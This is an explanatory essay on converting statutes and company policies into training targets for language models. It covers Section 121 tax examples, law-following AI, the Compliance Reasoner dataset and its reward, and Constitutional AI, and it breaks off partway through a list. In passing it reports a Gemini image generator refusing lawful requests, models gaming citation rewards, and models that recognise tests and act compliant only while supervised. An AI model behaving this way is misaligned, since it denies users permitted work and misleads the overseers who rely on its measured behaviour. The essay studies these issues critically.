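# Turning Legal and Regulatory Text into Training Targets for Language Models

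## Legal rules, company policies and the ways a model can be trained on them

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it by giving it answers to reproduce, or by scoring the answers it produces and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Some of the training material now comes from rules that people wrote for other people, such as statutes, regulations and internal company policies. For example, a tax software company wants answers that match the tax code, and a retailer wants its customer-service assistant to grant the refunds its policy allows and no others. In both cases, someone has to convert the text into a training target, which is what training pushes the model towards, such as an example answer to imitate, a label to match or a reward to maximise.

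Long before language models existed, programmers made computers apply legal rules by translating the rules into logical formulas or program code (Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, is a current example). Legal scholars who wrote about law-abiding machines usually had this method in mind. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe this older approach as hard-coding a small, fixed set of rules, and argue that models able to reason about law in ordinary language have made it outdated. Training a model on the rules avoids the translation, but it also produces no explicit rule that a lawyer could read and correct.

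### Norms and the texts that carry them

A norm is a single rule in a legal or policy text. A duty requires an act, such as filing a tax return, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one. A definition fixes what a word means in the text, and a grant of power lets a person or body change the legal position of others, for instance by issuing regulations. The kind of norm affects which training targets are sensible. For a duty, the target can be based on whether the model's output complies. Applying a definition wrongly is not itself a breach, but it causes an error in the result of some other norm. Training can easily produce a model that never does what a permission allows, because not doing it breaches no rule.

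Most of this appears in a few provisions of Section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main federal tax statute of the United States, which covers people who sell their home for more than they paid. The terms below are from the U.S. Code (2017), the official compilation of federal statutes. Subsection (a) excludes the gain from gross income if the seller owned the home, and used it as a principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the excluded gain at $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for a married couple who file a joint return if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the use test, and neither is ineligible under (b)(3). Paragraph (b)(3) denies the exclusion to anyone who, in the previous two years, made another sale to which subsection (a) applied.

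Subsection (c) makes an exception for sellers who fail the two-year tests or are barred by (b)(3), but who sell because of a change in place of employment, health or "unforeseen circumstances". The tests and the bar don't apply to them, but their cap is prorated according to the time that has passed.

A provision's wording is a poor guide to the kind of norm it contains. "Gross income shall not include gain" looks like a prohibition but is part of the definition of gross income. The Treasury Department restated the same rule in its regulations as a permission, writing that a taxpayer "may exclude" the gain. Subsection (c) also grants a power, since unforeseen circumstances count only to the extent that regulations provide.

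Several features of this section's drafting make it hard to convert. General rules come first and exceptions follow, sometimes with exceptions of their own. Paragraph (b)(3) limits (a), and (c) limits (b)(3), so a reader who stops one paragraph early will be confident of a wrong answer. Cross-references link provisions, and some point to other sections, as when (d)(6) takes its meaning of depreciation from section 1250. Defined terms differ from ordinary usage. A "period of nonqualified use" is time when the property was not the owner's principal residence, but the definition excludes, among other things, time before 2009.

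A legal term has open texture when the text does not settle whether it applies in some cases. "Unforeseen circumstances" is one such term. Treasury narrowed it in *§ 1.121-3 Reduced maximum exclusion for taxpayers failing to meet certain requirements*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under that rule, an event counts as unforeseen if the seller could not reasonably have anticipated it before buying and moving in. In Treasury's examples, a doubled condominium fee counts and traffic on an already busy road does not, which leaves many cases in between open to dispute.

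Legal texts also have an authoritative source, and copies lack its authority. The eCFR carries a notice that it is not an official legal edition. An unofficial online copy of the U.S. Code, *26 U.S.C. § 121. Exclusion of gain from sale of principal residence*, labels every paragraph but leaves (c)(1)(B)(ii) blank, where the official text has the words "2 years". That period is the denominator of the fraction that reduces the cap on excluded gain, so a developer who built examples from that copy would be missing a number needed to compute the reduced cap.

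Legal texts also change over time. In 2017 Congress rewrote the definition of a divorce instrument in (d)(3), but only for instruments signed after 2018 and for older ones whose later modification expressly adopts the change, so the two versions apply to different people. Official examples can also go out of date. In one from Treasury's regulation on the caps, *§ 1.121-2 Limitations*, a widow sells the family home early in 2002, less than a year after her husband's death, and can exclude only $250,000 of a $350,000 gain. That was correct for 2002, but in December 2007 Congress added (b)(4), which gives a surviving spouse the $500,000 cap for two years after the death. On the same facts today, she could exclude the whole gain. The example was still in the regulation in June 2026, and anyone who copied Treasury's examples into a training set as current law would train the model on the old answer.

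The caps may also change. They have not changed since 1997, and a stalled bill would double both and index them to inflation, as Carbonaro (2026) reported in *Map shows where home sellers could get biggest tax break*.

### Four sales

Suppose four people each sell a home at a gain of $300,000. Each has owned and lived in the home for at least two of the last five years, and none has claimed depreciation or has any period of nonqualified use.

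| Seller | Further facts | Deciding provision | Maximum exclusion | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single seller | None | (b)(1) | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Married couple | Joint return; both lived there; neither falls under (b)(3) | (b)(2)(A) | $500,000 | $0 |
| Recent seller | Single; excluded the gain on another home 18 months earlier | (b)(3) | $0 | $300,000 |
| Job mover | Same as the recent seller, but sells because of a new job | (c) | $187,500 | $112,500 |

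Treasury's examples in the eCFR's § 1.121-2 confirm these results. A wife with a $300,000 gain on her own former home can exclude only $250,000 and is taxed on the other $50,000. A couple with a gain of $256,000 pay no tax on it. A man who moves out of his townhouse, sells it two years later and excludes the gain cannot exclude any gain when he sells his next home the following year, even though he has lived there long enough.

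The job mover's calculation takes more steps. Paragraph (b)(3) would deny the exclusion, but because the sale is by reason of a change in place of employment, (c) allows one with a smaller cap. Under paragraph (g) of the eCFR's § 1.121-3, the numerator of the fraction is the shortest of three periods: time owned, time lived in, and time since the earlier sale. Here the numerator is 18 months and the denominator is 24 months, so the cap is 18/24 × $250,000 = $187,500. Subtracting this from $300,000 leaves $112,500. Whether the new job was the reason for selling is a question of fact, but under Treasury's safe harbour the sale qualifies automatically if the seller was still living in the home when the job changed and the new workplace is at least 50 miles farther from it than the old one was. A seller who does not meet the 50-mile test can still qualify if the job was the primary reason for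 the sale.

The bar that applies to the recent seller counts only an earlier sale "to which subsection (a) applied", a condition that is easy to omit. Subsection (f) lets a taxpayer elect to keep a sale outside the section, so a seller who had made that election for the earlier home, perhaps because the gain on it was tiny, would still get the full $250,000 exclusion on this one. A training example that reads "sold another home 18 months ago, therefore no exclusion" gives the right answer for the recent seller but misstates the rule by leaving out this condition.

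### Company policies

Internal policies resemble statutes, with duties, exceptions and defined terms, but a company writes its own policy for its own purposes, such as limiting losses or avoiding embarrassment over a product. It need not publish the policy, can rewrite it overnight, and can waive a rule for a customer it wants to keep. By contrast, no tax official may raise the $250,000 cap for a sympathetic seller. Where the law allows discretion, it generally names who holds it. Treasury's regulation, for example, lets the Commissioner of Internal Revenue designate further events as unforeseen. A refund policy may leave the same discretion to whoever answers the phone, and the practice of waiving rules may not be written down anywhere.

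AI developers also write policies of this sort for the models themselves, such as OpenAI's "model spec" and Anthropic's "constitution", which set out how a model should behave. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by lawyers and computer scientists, finds these documents less developed than law. They illustrate a principle such as "uphold fairness" with a few short scenarios, whereas a court system would have built up many decided cases. Anthropic's original constitution contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on how to resolve the conflicts, a problem Anthropic tried to fix in a revised version. The documents do overlap with law, however. The original constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and OpenAI's spec requires compliance with applicable law.

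### Four ways to put a text to work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. A prompt x might set out the job mover's facts, and the answer y might be a short explanation ending in $112,500. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁). This raises the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the answer, given the prompt and the words before it. The formula doesn't refer to section 121, so the model has the legal reasoning to imitate only if the answer cites (c) and works through the fraction instead of giving just the number.

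In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer assigns each a reward r(x, y), and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behaviour. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks the final figure, or another model that compares the answer with written principles. A check on the figure alone is cheap and blunt. A model that ignores caps altogether earns full marks on the married couple, and one that never grants any exclusion earns full marks on the recent seller. Only a spread of cases, or a scorer that reads the reasoning, separates these models from one that applies the statute. (Researchers in this field also call the model under training a "policy", which has nothing to do with company policies.)

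Continued pretraining uses running text, such as statutes, regulations, rulings and commentary, instead of questions and answers. The model learns to predict every word, with the same kind of loss summed over the whole document. This builds familiarity with legal vocabulary, structure and argument, but it doesn't instruct the model to act on what the text says. Outdated pages also count as much as current ones unless someone removes or labels them. The original training data of general models already contains a good deal of such material, including case law, legislation and treatises. Kolt and colleagues suggest adding more or repeating what is already there.

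The alternative to all three is an in-context policy, in which the developer leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the text to the model each time, usually in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's message. If Congress doubles the caps, someone replaces two numbers in the prompt and the next answer can use them. But the text takes up space and computation on every use, and the model may still misread it or fail to apply a paragraph in the middle. Internalisation means training a policy into the weights so that nobody has to supply the text at the time of use. This avoids the extra space and computation but makes the policy harder to replace. Kolt and colleagues note that changes to pretraining, and some changes to later training, may cost far more than changes to a system prompt.

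### Law as a target

Developers can write whatever specification they like for a model, but they can also train it on law. Kolt and colleagues use the term legal alignment for the study of AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Their survey covers borrowing lawyers' methods of interpretation and legal structures such as the duties of an agent to a principal, but the simplest approach, using the content of the law as the standard of behaviour, is the one that bears on training targets. Under this approach, a coding agent that builds a website would respect copyright, whether or not copyright law formally binds software.

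O'Keefe and colleagues argue for a narrower and more demanding version. They want AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, to refuse illegal actions even when the person they serve asks for them. An agent that does whatever its principal intends is "intent-aligned", and if that principal is crooked, the agent becomes what they call an AI henchman. Value-alignment adds ethical limits, usually chosen by the developer, while law-alignment uses the law as the limit. O'Keefe introduced the idea in an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*. In an online discussion of that essay, a commenter objected that a system that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. The essay's definition required compliance only with some defined set of rules, not with every law in force. The 2025 article is broader and refers to core parts of constitutional and criminal law. By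 May 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues were using "law-following AI" for three related concepts, the first of which is a form of agentic AI technology.

The main argument for training models on law rather than company values is public legitimacy. Legislatures debate in the open, citizens can vote them out, and courts have to give reasons, whereas a few employees write a model specification. O'Keefe and colleagues point to Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Many people took this as the company's politics overriding lawful requests. The argument has force, but it weakens with each choice made in turning a statute into training data, because the legislature didn't approve those choices. Congress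 voted on the words of section 121, but not on which paragraphs a contractor would cover or on the model answer for a seller whose new job is 46 miles farther away.

In their survey, Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound". Plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and a system that merely avoids illegality could still flatter or neglect its users. Kolt and colleagues also count it as an advantage that legislatures update the law without any help from AI developers. A model trained on last year's law does not update with it, which they acknowledge by asking developers to refresh both training resources and tests as the law changes.

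Before legal text can become training data, someone has to decide which law applies. The options could include the law of the place where the system runs, where its developer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions live, and it is unsettled who gets to choose. Kolt and colleagues suggest putting jurisdictional rules in the system prompt and giving the system a knowledge base for each jurisdiction to consult while it works. This would keep much of what varies between jurisdictions out of the model's weights.

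The method of interpretation can also change how a case is labeled. Textualists read a statute by its plain meaning, while purposivists read it by its aim. In one of Treasury's examples, a homeowner wins the lottery and sells their house to buy a bigger one. Treasury denies the reduced exclusion because the reason for the sale is an improvement in the owner's finances. An annotator working only from the words of the statute could easily have allowed it, because a lottery win is hard to foresee.

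The developer must also choose between a probabilistic specification, under which the system complies at some measured rate, and a formal guarantee. SFT and RL offer a measured rate. This is weaker assurance than a short program gives for a calculation like 18/24 × $250,000, which the program can get right every time, but no one has a comparable program for fraud or negligence.

### Objections

Law is often vague, inconsistent or disputed, which seems to make it a poor standard to train on. Kolt and colleagues agree that law has these flaws, but reply that all rules written in ordinary language share them, including company specifications. Legal systems at least have remedies: precedent, maxims for reading statutes, and rules about who may change the rules. This is a fair defense of law, but it is less convincing for a dataset built from legal rules, because the dataset doesn't come with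 courts to settle disputes about them. A taxpayer can contest an official's reading of "unforeseen circumstances", but a wrong label in the dataset stays wrong until the developer happens to notice it.

Full compliance may also be undesirable. Lawmakers wrote most laws expecting partial enforcement, and few people want a car that keeps to the speed limit on the way to the emergency room. For this reason among others, O'Keefe and colleagues allow that even law-following systems may occasionally break the law. There are also laws that nobody should follow. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, and they offer international human rights as a possible backstop. They recognize that a system that picks which laws to obey undermines the equal application of law, which was much of the reason for choosing law. I do not think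 either work resolves this, and perhaps no general formula could.

Some legal concepts are hard to apply to software. Fraud and many crimes depend on intent, and it is unclear what would count as intent in an AI system. Conduct that is harmless when one person does it may cause damage when a million agents do it at once, and there may be no statute against it.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, disputes the claim that training a model on law avoids disagreements over values. Laws lag behind social change and can embody the biases of dominant groups. The more serious problem is that a developer has to choose between the letter of the law and its spirit. A system trained on the letter will tend to find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose. A system trained on the spirit has to infer the rule's purpose, which takes the same contested moral judgment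 that training on law was meant to avoid. The dilemma is real, but its severity depends on the rule. Deciding whether a reasonable person would have anticipated a seller's misfortune takes a good deal of moral judgment, while applying the two-year bar in (b)(3) takes very little.

Hernandez Delgado's remaining objection is technical: the 2025 article gives no argument that law is easier to train into a model than any other standard. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour to pass. The danger is "performative compliance", lawful conduct that lasts only as long as the supervision does. The proponents partly agree. O'Keefe and colleagues say that AI agents will not follow the law by default, because current training methods give no strong guarantee even when developers sincerely try. Hernandez Delgado proposes a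 benchmark for legal compliance that tests whether behaviour changes with the context, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's self-concept, and continued monitoring after release.

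## How a statute becomes fine-tuning examples

In *Safety Compliance*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology converted two whole laws into fine-tuning examples and published most of the prompts they used. The laws were the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. The resulting model, Compliance Reasoner, reads an account of what an AI system or its operator did and answers "prohibited" or "permitted".

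### From the regulation to the trained model

A regulation is organized as a tree. Chapters branch into articles and articles into paragraphs, and the smallest numbered items are the leaves. Hu and colleagues follow every path from the root to a leaf and join the text along it into one passage, which they call a seed. One seed starts at the title of the AI Act and runs through Article 5(1), the list of prohibited practices, to point (h), which bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of a few purposes. The seed ends at sub-point (iii), which gives one of those purposes, finding a person suspected of certain serious crimes. The reason to use paths instead of single clauses is that sub-point (iii) is only a phrase until the text above it makes it part of a rule with an exception.

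DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight Chinese model, then turns each seed into two cases, one that the law should prohibit and one that it should permit. Each case must include the parties, facts, legal issues, arguments and jurisdiction, and the facts must not give away the verdict. This produced 1,684 cases from 842 AI Act seeds and 1,012 cases from 506 GDPR seeds. For the facial recognition seed, the model wrote about the German Federal Police switching on a system at Berlin Central Station for 48 hours and catching a suspected human trafficker.

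Hu and colleagues split the cases at random into equal training and test sets. To get reasoning for a smaller model to imitate, they give DeepSeek-V3.1 the rules, the facts and the verdict, and ask it to work out step by step why the case is prohibited or permitted. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion weights, learns by SFT to reproduce this reasoning and to put its verdict in a box at the end. (Training a small model on a larger model's output is known as distillation.) RL then rewards it for correct verdicts. Each step discards part of the law or of the case:

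| Step | Input | Output | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into paths | The whole law | One seed per leaf | Exceptions, conditions and definitions on other branches |
| Writing cases | A seed and a chosen verdict | A case file | The kind of norm; cases outside the law or open to dispute |
| Keeping the facts | The case file | The factual background | The arguments and the jurisdiction |
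| Explaining the verdict | Rules, facts and verdict | A line of reasoning | Any doubt about the verdict |
| SFT | The reasoning | Changed weights | The link from an answer to a provision and its date |
| RL | The model's answers | A reward | The article cited and the quality of the reasoning |

### What lies beside the path

A path contains only a leaf and the text above it, so it misses the exceptions that drafters often put beside a rule. In section 121, the path to the $250,000 cap in (b)(1) consists of the section heading, the heading of subsection (b) and one sentence about the cap. It leaves out the couples' cap in (b)(2)(A), the bar on recent sellers in (b)(3) and the reduced cap in (c), as well as the exclusion that the cap limits, which is in (a).

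A model that generates cases from that seed could mislabel them. It could label a married couple's exclusion of a $300,000 gain on their joint return as prohibited, although the law allows it. It could also label a $200,000 exclusion by the job mover from the earlier example as permitted because it is under $250,000, although that seller's cap is $187,500. A capable model will often avoid these mistakes because its training data covered section 121, but then the labels are correct only because of that training, and nobody can confirm them from the seed.

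Something like this seems to have happened in the Berlin case. Article 5(3) of the AI Act requires prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. That paragraph is not on the path, but DeepSeek-V3.1 still included a judicial authorisation. Article 5(2), which is also not on the path, requires the police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and, except in urgent cases, to register the system in an EU database first. The case mentions neither. Hu and colleagues print the case without a verdict. It reads like a permitted use, but a careful lawyer would ask about the assessment and the registration before agreeing.

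Real disputes rarely involve only one part of a regulation. To build a later dataset, *OmniCompliance-100K*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) searched the web for cases matching individual rules and recorded which other rules each source cited. In the GDPR, Articles 5 to 11 (the principles), 32 and 33 (security and breaches) and 44 (transfers abroad) were strongly linked to articles throughout the regulation. A seed for the right of access in Article 15 contains none of these widely linked articles.

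### Provisions that nobody can break

Every leaf gets a prohibited case and a permitted case, whatever kind of norm it contains. Article 3 of the AI Act defines terms such as "provider", Article 65 sets up a European Artificial Intelligence Board, Article 97 covers the European Commission's power to adopt further rules, and Article 113 sets the dates from which the Act applies. To write a prohibited case for the definition of "provider", the model must take a duty from another article, so the verdict depends on a rule that is not in the seed.

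An earlier project by the same group gives a rough idea of how many provisions this affects. For *PrivaCI-Bench*, a benchmark of privacy and AI cases, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built similar trees and marked which provisions permit or prohibit a flow of information. They marked 430 of 842 nodes in the AI Act and 176 of 679 in the GDPR. Because they looked only at information flows, some of the unmarked provisions do regulate other conduct. Still, about half of the AI Act nodes had neither label, whereas the Compliance Reasoner dataset has a prohibited and a permitted case for each of its 842 AI Act seeds.

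If forced labels were a problem, accuracy should be lowest in the chapters on institutions and procedure. Hu and colleagues report accuracy by chapter, but their chapter numbers can't be right. The percentages they give for Chapters IV and VIII of the AI Act fit 55 and 40 test cases. At two cases per seed, 55 cases need at least 28 seeds, but Chapter IV is a single article with seven paragraphs, and Chapter VIII is also a single article. The GDPR results have the same problem, with 44 test cases for Chapter 10, which contains two short articles.

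Another mistake affects the results of applying the trained model, Compliance Reasoner, to ordinary safety data. Hu and colleagues had it assign prompts and responses from four existing datasets to chapters of the AI Act. They report that most fell under Chapter 2, the prohibitions, and "Chapter 13 (penalties)", and say this agrees with common sense. In both the Regulation and their own appendix, penalties are in Chapter XII, and Chapter XIII contains the final provisions, including an amendment to the rules on tractors. Neither chapter describes unsafe conduct, so a prompt asking for help with a crime doesn't belong in either.

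The dataset has only two labels, and neither fits a case that falls outside the law or one on which competent lawyers would disagree. Whether the Berlin operation was "strictly necessary" is a matter of judgment, but the training target for it, as for every other case, is a definite verdict.

### What the reward pays for

In the RL stage, the reward for an answer is

R = R_format × (R_comply + α), with α = 1/9.

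R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_comply is 1 if the verdict in the box matches the label and 0 otherwise. An answer scores 0 if the layout is broken, 1/9 if the layout is right but the verdict is wrong, and 10/9 if both are right.

The model writes five answers to each question. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each reward with the average for the group:

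Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose all five answers have the right layout and three have the right verdict. The mean reward is 0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so A is about +0.82 for the right answers and −1.22 for the wrong ones. Because α adds the same amount to all five rewards, it cancels out, and only the verdict determines which answers training favours. The α term matters only when some answers break the layout.

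If the label for the Berlin case is "permitted", an answer that reaches that verdict gets 10/9 whether it relies on Article 5(1)(h)(iii), relies on Article 50, which is about telling people when they are dealing with certain AI systems, or cites an article that doesn't exist. GRPO applies the same A to every word of an answer, so the wrong citation becomes more likely along with the right verdict. Guessing also gets the full reward about half the time.

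This falls short of the paper's own standard. Hu and colleagues define a valid compliance judgment as one whose reasoning identifies the relevant norms and applies them correctly, but their reward checks for neither. The SFT stage does provide citations to imitate, and a penalty for drifting from the SFT model may preserve some of them. Hu and colleagues do not report how often the trained model cites the article in the seed, which would be a simple check. In *Judging by the Rules*, a paper on the modern slavery statements that some countries require from companies, Xu, Arodi and colleagues argue that accurate classification is not enough for high-stakes compliance work, and that legal experts need transparent output aligned with the rules.

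Several projects reward models for more than the verdict. *LexReward* (2026) scores Chinese legal answers with rubrics for style, legal elements and the chain of reasoning. *LegalOne* (2026) rewards the model for listing every provision that applies to the facts, and counts a provision as found if its wording overlaps enough with the official text. Overlap is a weak test for statutes because replacing "two years" with "five years" changes only one word.

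The reward in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. An evaluator scores an answer 1 if the statutes it cites directly support its conclusion, 0.5 if they might, and 0 if they contradict it or are irrelevant, so the Article 50 answer should score 0. However, models can game citation rewards too. In an experiment that added a reward for citing authentic statutes, ordinary GRPO earned more of that reward than the project's own method, which schedules the reward differently, but did worse on the legal task.

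*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes scoring a model's answers with a proof checker. The checker would use a formal version of the law to reward each intermediate conclusion that follows from it, as well as the final verdict. A right answer reached through the wrong article would score lower. But someone would first have to translate the statute into formal rules, which training on text was supposed to avoid.

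### What training gained

Before Compliance Reasoner, the same group trained a model on the same two laws and on HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Context Reasoner*). Like Compliance Reasoner, that model learned from distilled reasoning and then from RL, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise. It also had a third label, "not related". The table gives Compliance Reasoner's accuracy on the test cases, where random guessing would score 50%.

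| Model | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.41% | 65.42% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 59.03% | 64.03% |
| Context Reasoner | 57.24% | 62.85% |
| Compliance Reasoner, SFT only | 63.66% | 75.69% |
| Compliance Reasoner, SFT and RL | 66.86% | 77.27% |

After training, the model answered 88 more of the 842 AI Act test cases correctly, and 60 more of the 506 GDPR cases. Most of this gain came from SFT, and RL added only 27 AI Act cases and 8 GDPR cases. Hu and colleagues also report results for a second base model, Qwen2.5-7B, but the row for its RL version is identical to Compliance Reasoner's in every chapter of both laws. That looks like a copying error, so the row can't count as a replication.

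The split into training and test sets may also inflate the trained model's score. If Hu and colleagues assigned cases individually, about half of the test cases have a counterpart in the training set, written from the same seed but with the opposite verdict. The test would then measure performance on provisions the model has already trained on. Context Reasoner, which was trained on thousands of other cases about the same two laws, does about as well on the new cases as an untrained model, which suggests that the gains are narrow.

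### Why the scores are low

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote these cases, but when asked to judge them, it gives the intended verdict in only 59% and 64% of them. The mismatch could come from the labels, the facts or the test question.

Some labels may be wrong because DeepSeek-V3.1 had to produce both verdicts for every seed, including seeds that can't support both. Three PhD students specialising in computational linguistics and law rated 50 cases for each law from 1 to 5 on alignment with the regulation, coherence, and relevance to the safety of language models. All the averages were above 95%, but those percentages are ratings divided by five, so the lowest possible rating would still count as 20%. More importantly, Hu and colleagues do not describe asking anyone to decide a case without seeing its label. A plausible case about the right article could score 5 on all three criteria even if its verdict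 was wrong.

The facts may be incomplete, since the model had to avoid giving the answer away. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for missing facts in the AI Act and GDPR cases that Context Reasoner used. It broke the laws into questions and let models answer "not sure" or "none of the above". GPT-4o-mini gave one of these answers at least once in 99% of the GDPR cases and in all of the AI Act cases, for about five questions per case. In one case, Microsoft updates its privacy policy and tells all its users. The label is "permitted", but Gemini 2.5 Flash found no lawful basis for processing the data and answered "prohibited", which Li and colleagues concede may be correct.

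DeepSeek-V3.1 was also given the rules when it wrote the cases, but may not have been given them at the test. Hu and colleagues do not print the test question for Compliance Reasoner. The test question for Context Reasoner names the law and describes the event, but includes none of the law's articles. Supplying the text can help a good deal. In *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose consistently when they gave models the applicable articles and notes on who sent what information to whom. When an automatic search chose the articles instead, accuracy on the GDPR fell for all three models they tested.

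The missing facts and articles can't easily explain everything, because Context Reasoner's cases lack them too and models still do well on those cases. Before any legal training, Qwen3-8B got 83% of Context Reasoner's AI Act cases right with three labels to choose from, but only 56% of the newer cases with two labels.

Still, the older cases may be easy for the wrong reasons. The GDPR cases labeled "prohibited" are real enforcement cases, while the "permitted" ones are mostly passages from company privacy policies, so a model can do well by recognising the type of document. For the AI Act, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write a case for each of 3,000 combinations of answers to an online compliance questionnaire. Those labels are consistent with the questionnaire, but a court might disagree with it. On balance, wrong or arguable labels seem the most likely main cause of the low scores on the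 new cases. Having lawyers decide a sample blind would help check this, as would repeating the test with each case's seed attached.

The older cases also let us compare training a model with supplying the rules. In *ContextLens*, GPT-4o-mini answered questions about the law, and fixed rules turned its answers into a verdict. This method averaged 89.99% without training, compared with 88.25% for Context Reasoner. The AI Act result is partly circular because the questions come from the questionnaire that produced the labels. On the GDPR alone, Context Reasoner scored slightly higher, 92.19% to 91.87%.

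Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection*, also keep the rule in the input, but they train their models. Each example pairs one GDPR requirement with one clause from a data processing contract, and the model decides whether the clause satisfies the requirement. Each verdict is easy to trace to its rule because the rule is part of the input. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 combines missed matches and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but the best on HIPAA was 0.56. They conclude that training on the GDPR carries over poorly.

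The Hong Kong group has since moved from invented cases to real ones. For *OmniCompliance-100K*, a search agent collected 106,009 cases for 12,985 rules from 74 laws and policies, including those of platforms such as Reddit and GitHub. The best model tested averaged 93.65% on major laws such as the AI Act and the GDPR, though this is an F1 score and isn't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues kept the paths and the two labels. One example they print is a border surveillance project that ran from 2017 to 2020, before the AI Act existed, so its outcome can't be a ruling under the Act. They print it with Article 5(1)(h) again, but this time the text stops just before "unless".

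### Knowing the law and acting on it

Other projects train models on legal tasks that don't involve judging compliance. *FLawN-T5* (Niklaus et al., 2024) describes LawInstruct, a collection of 12 million legal questions and tasks with answers, from 17 jurisdictions and in 24 languages. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2024) reports that a small model fine-tuned on 260 classification tasks about American court decisions, such as identifying the legal issue in a case, did better than GPT-4 on almost all of them. The targets in both projects are answers about the law, so a model that learns to produce them could still draft a fraudulent invoice when a user asks for one.

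Compliance Reasoner resembles these projects more than its name suggests, because it judges conduct that someone else describes. It could therefore be useful as a guardrail, a separate model that checks what another model receives and writes. Hu and colleagues compare it with existing guardrails, including Llama Guard, which scored about 48% on both laws. But neither they nor the Context Reasoner project tested whether their own model refuses to help with something it would label "prohibited".

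Training for lawful conduct needs a different kind of example, in which the prompt is a request and the target is how the model should respond. The statute often doesn't specify this response. Article 5 prohibits police from routinely scanning every face in a station, but it doesn't cover what a coding assistant should do when a police contractor asks for help with the camera software. The assistant could refuse, ask about the purpose, or build the system with a warning about the conditions in Article 5. The developer has to choose one of these responses before it can write the training target.

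## How an organisation's own policy is trained into a model

When a statute doesn't specify how a model should respond, a company can do so in its own policy. An AI developer's safety policy might require the model to refuse and suggest a lawful alternative, and an airline's might require it to get the customer's consent before changing a booking. The company then has to turn the policy into training data. Four methods of doing this differ in how much of the policy's wording they include in training, which affects how much of the policy the model can later recall and apply.

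| Method | Role of the policy text | What the model trains on | Policy wording in that material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Guides a model that critiques and compares answers | Revised answers, then a score | Almost none |
| Deliberative alignment | Guides the reasoning and the scoring | Reasoning that cites the policy, then a score | Whatever the reasoning quotes or paraphrases |
| Explanatory documents | Source for documents, stories and advice | Prose about the policy, then conversations | A great deal, mostly restated |
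| Internalisation of a business policy | Source for exercises on each rule | Paraphrases, questions, simulated cases and completed tasks | Nearly all, apart from rules the sorting step misses |

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers using about ten written principles instead of human labels for harmfulness. The usual method relied on tens of thousands of human judgments about which of two answers was better. Writing the policy as ten principles lets anyone read it and object to it, which they couldn't do when it was implicit in that many judgments.

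The first stage starts with a model that helps everyone, including people with bad intentions. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The model then receives an instruction to identify ways in which its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and it writes a critique about invasion of privacy. After a second instruction, it rewrites the answer to advise against hacking and warn of legal trouble. This cycle can run several times, with a principle drawn at random each time. SFT then uses only the original prompt and the last revision, without the critiques or principles.

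In the RL stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. A preference model learns from these choices to score any answer, and that score is the reward. For helpfulness, the preference model still learns from human labels. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm, partly because it explained its objections instead of dodging the question.

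This works for broad principles that the model has already learned. The instruction in the wifi example refers to the law only with the word "illegal", so the model has to rely on what it learned about the law in earlier training. A retailer's policy is harder to convey this way. Suppose it allows refunds for 30 days, or 60 for members. The comparisons would favour answers that refuse a non-member on day 45, but the model would have to infer both numbers from many such pairs, and a model that had only learned to get stricter after about a month would score well on most of them.

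Bai and colleagues also admit they chose the principles in "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and recommend that a wider group redevelop them.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a method that teaches the model the text of the policy, so that it doesn't have to reverse-engineer the policy from examples. The method requires a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI used it on its o-series models, beginning with o1. Training has five steps:

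1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
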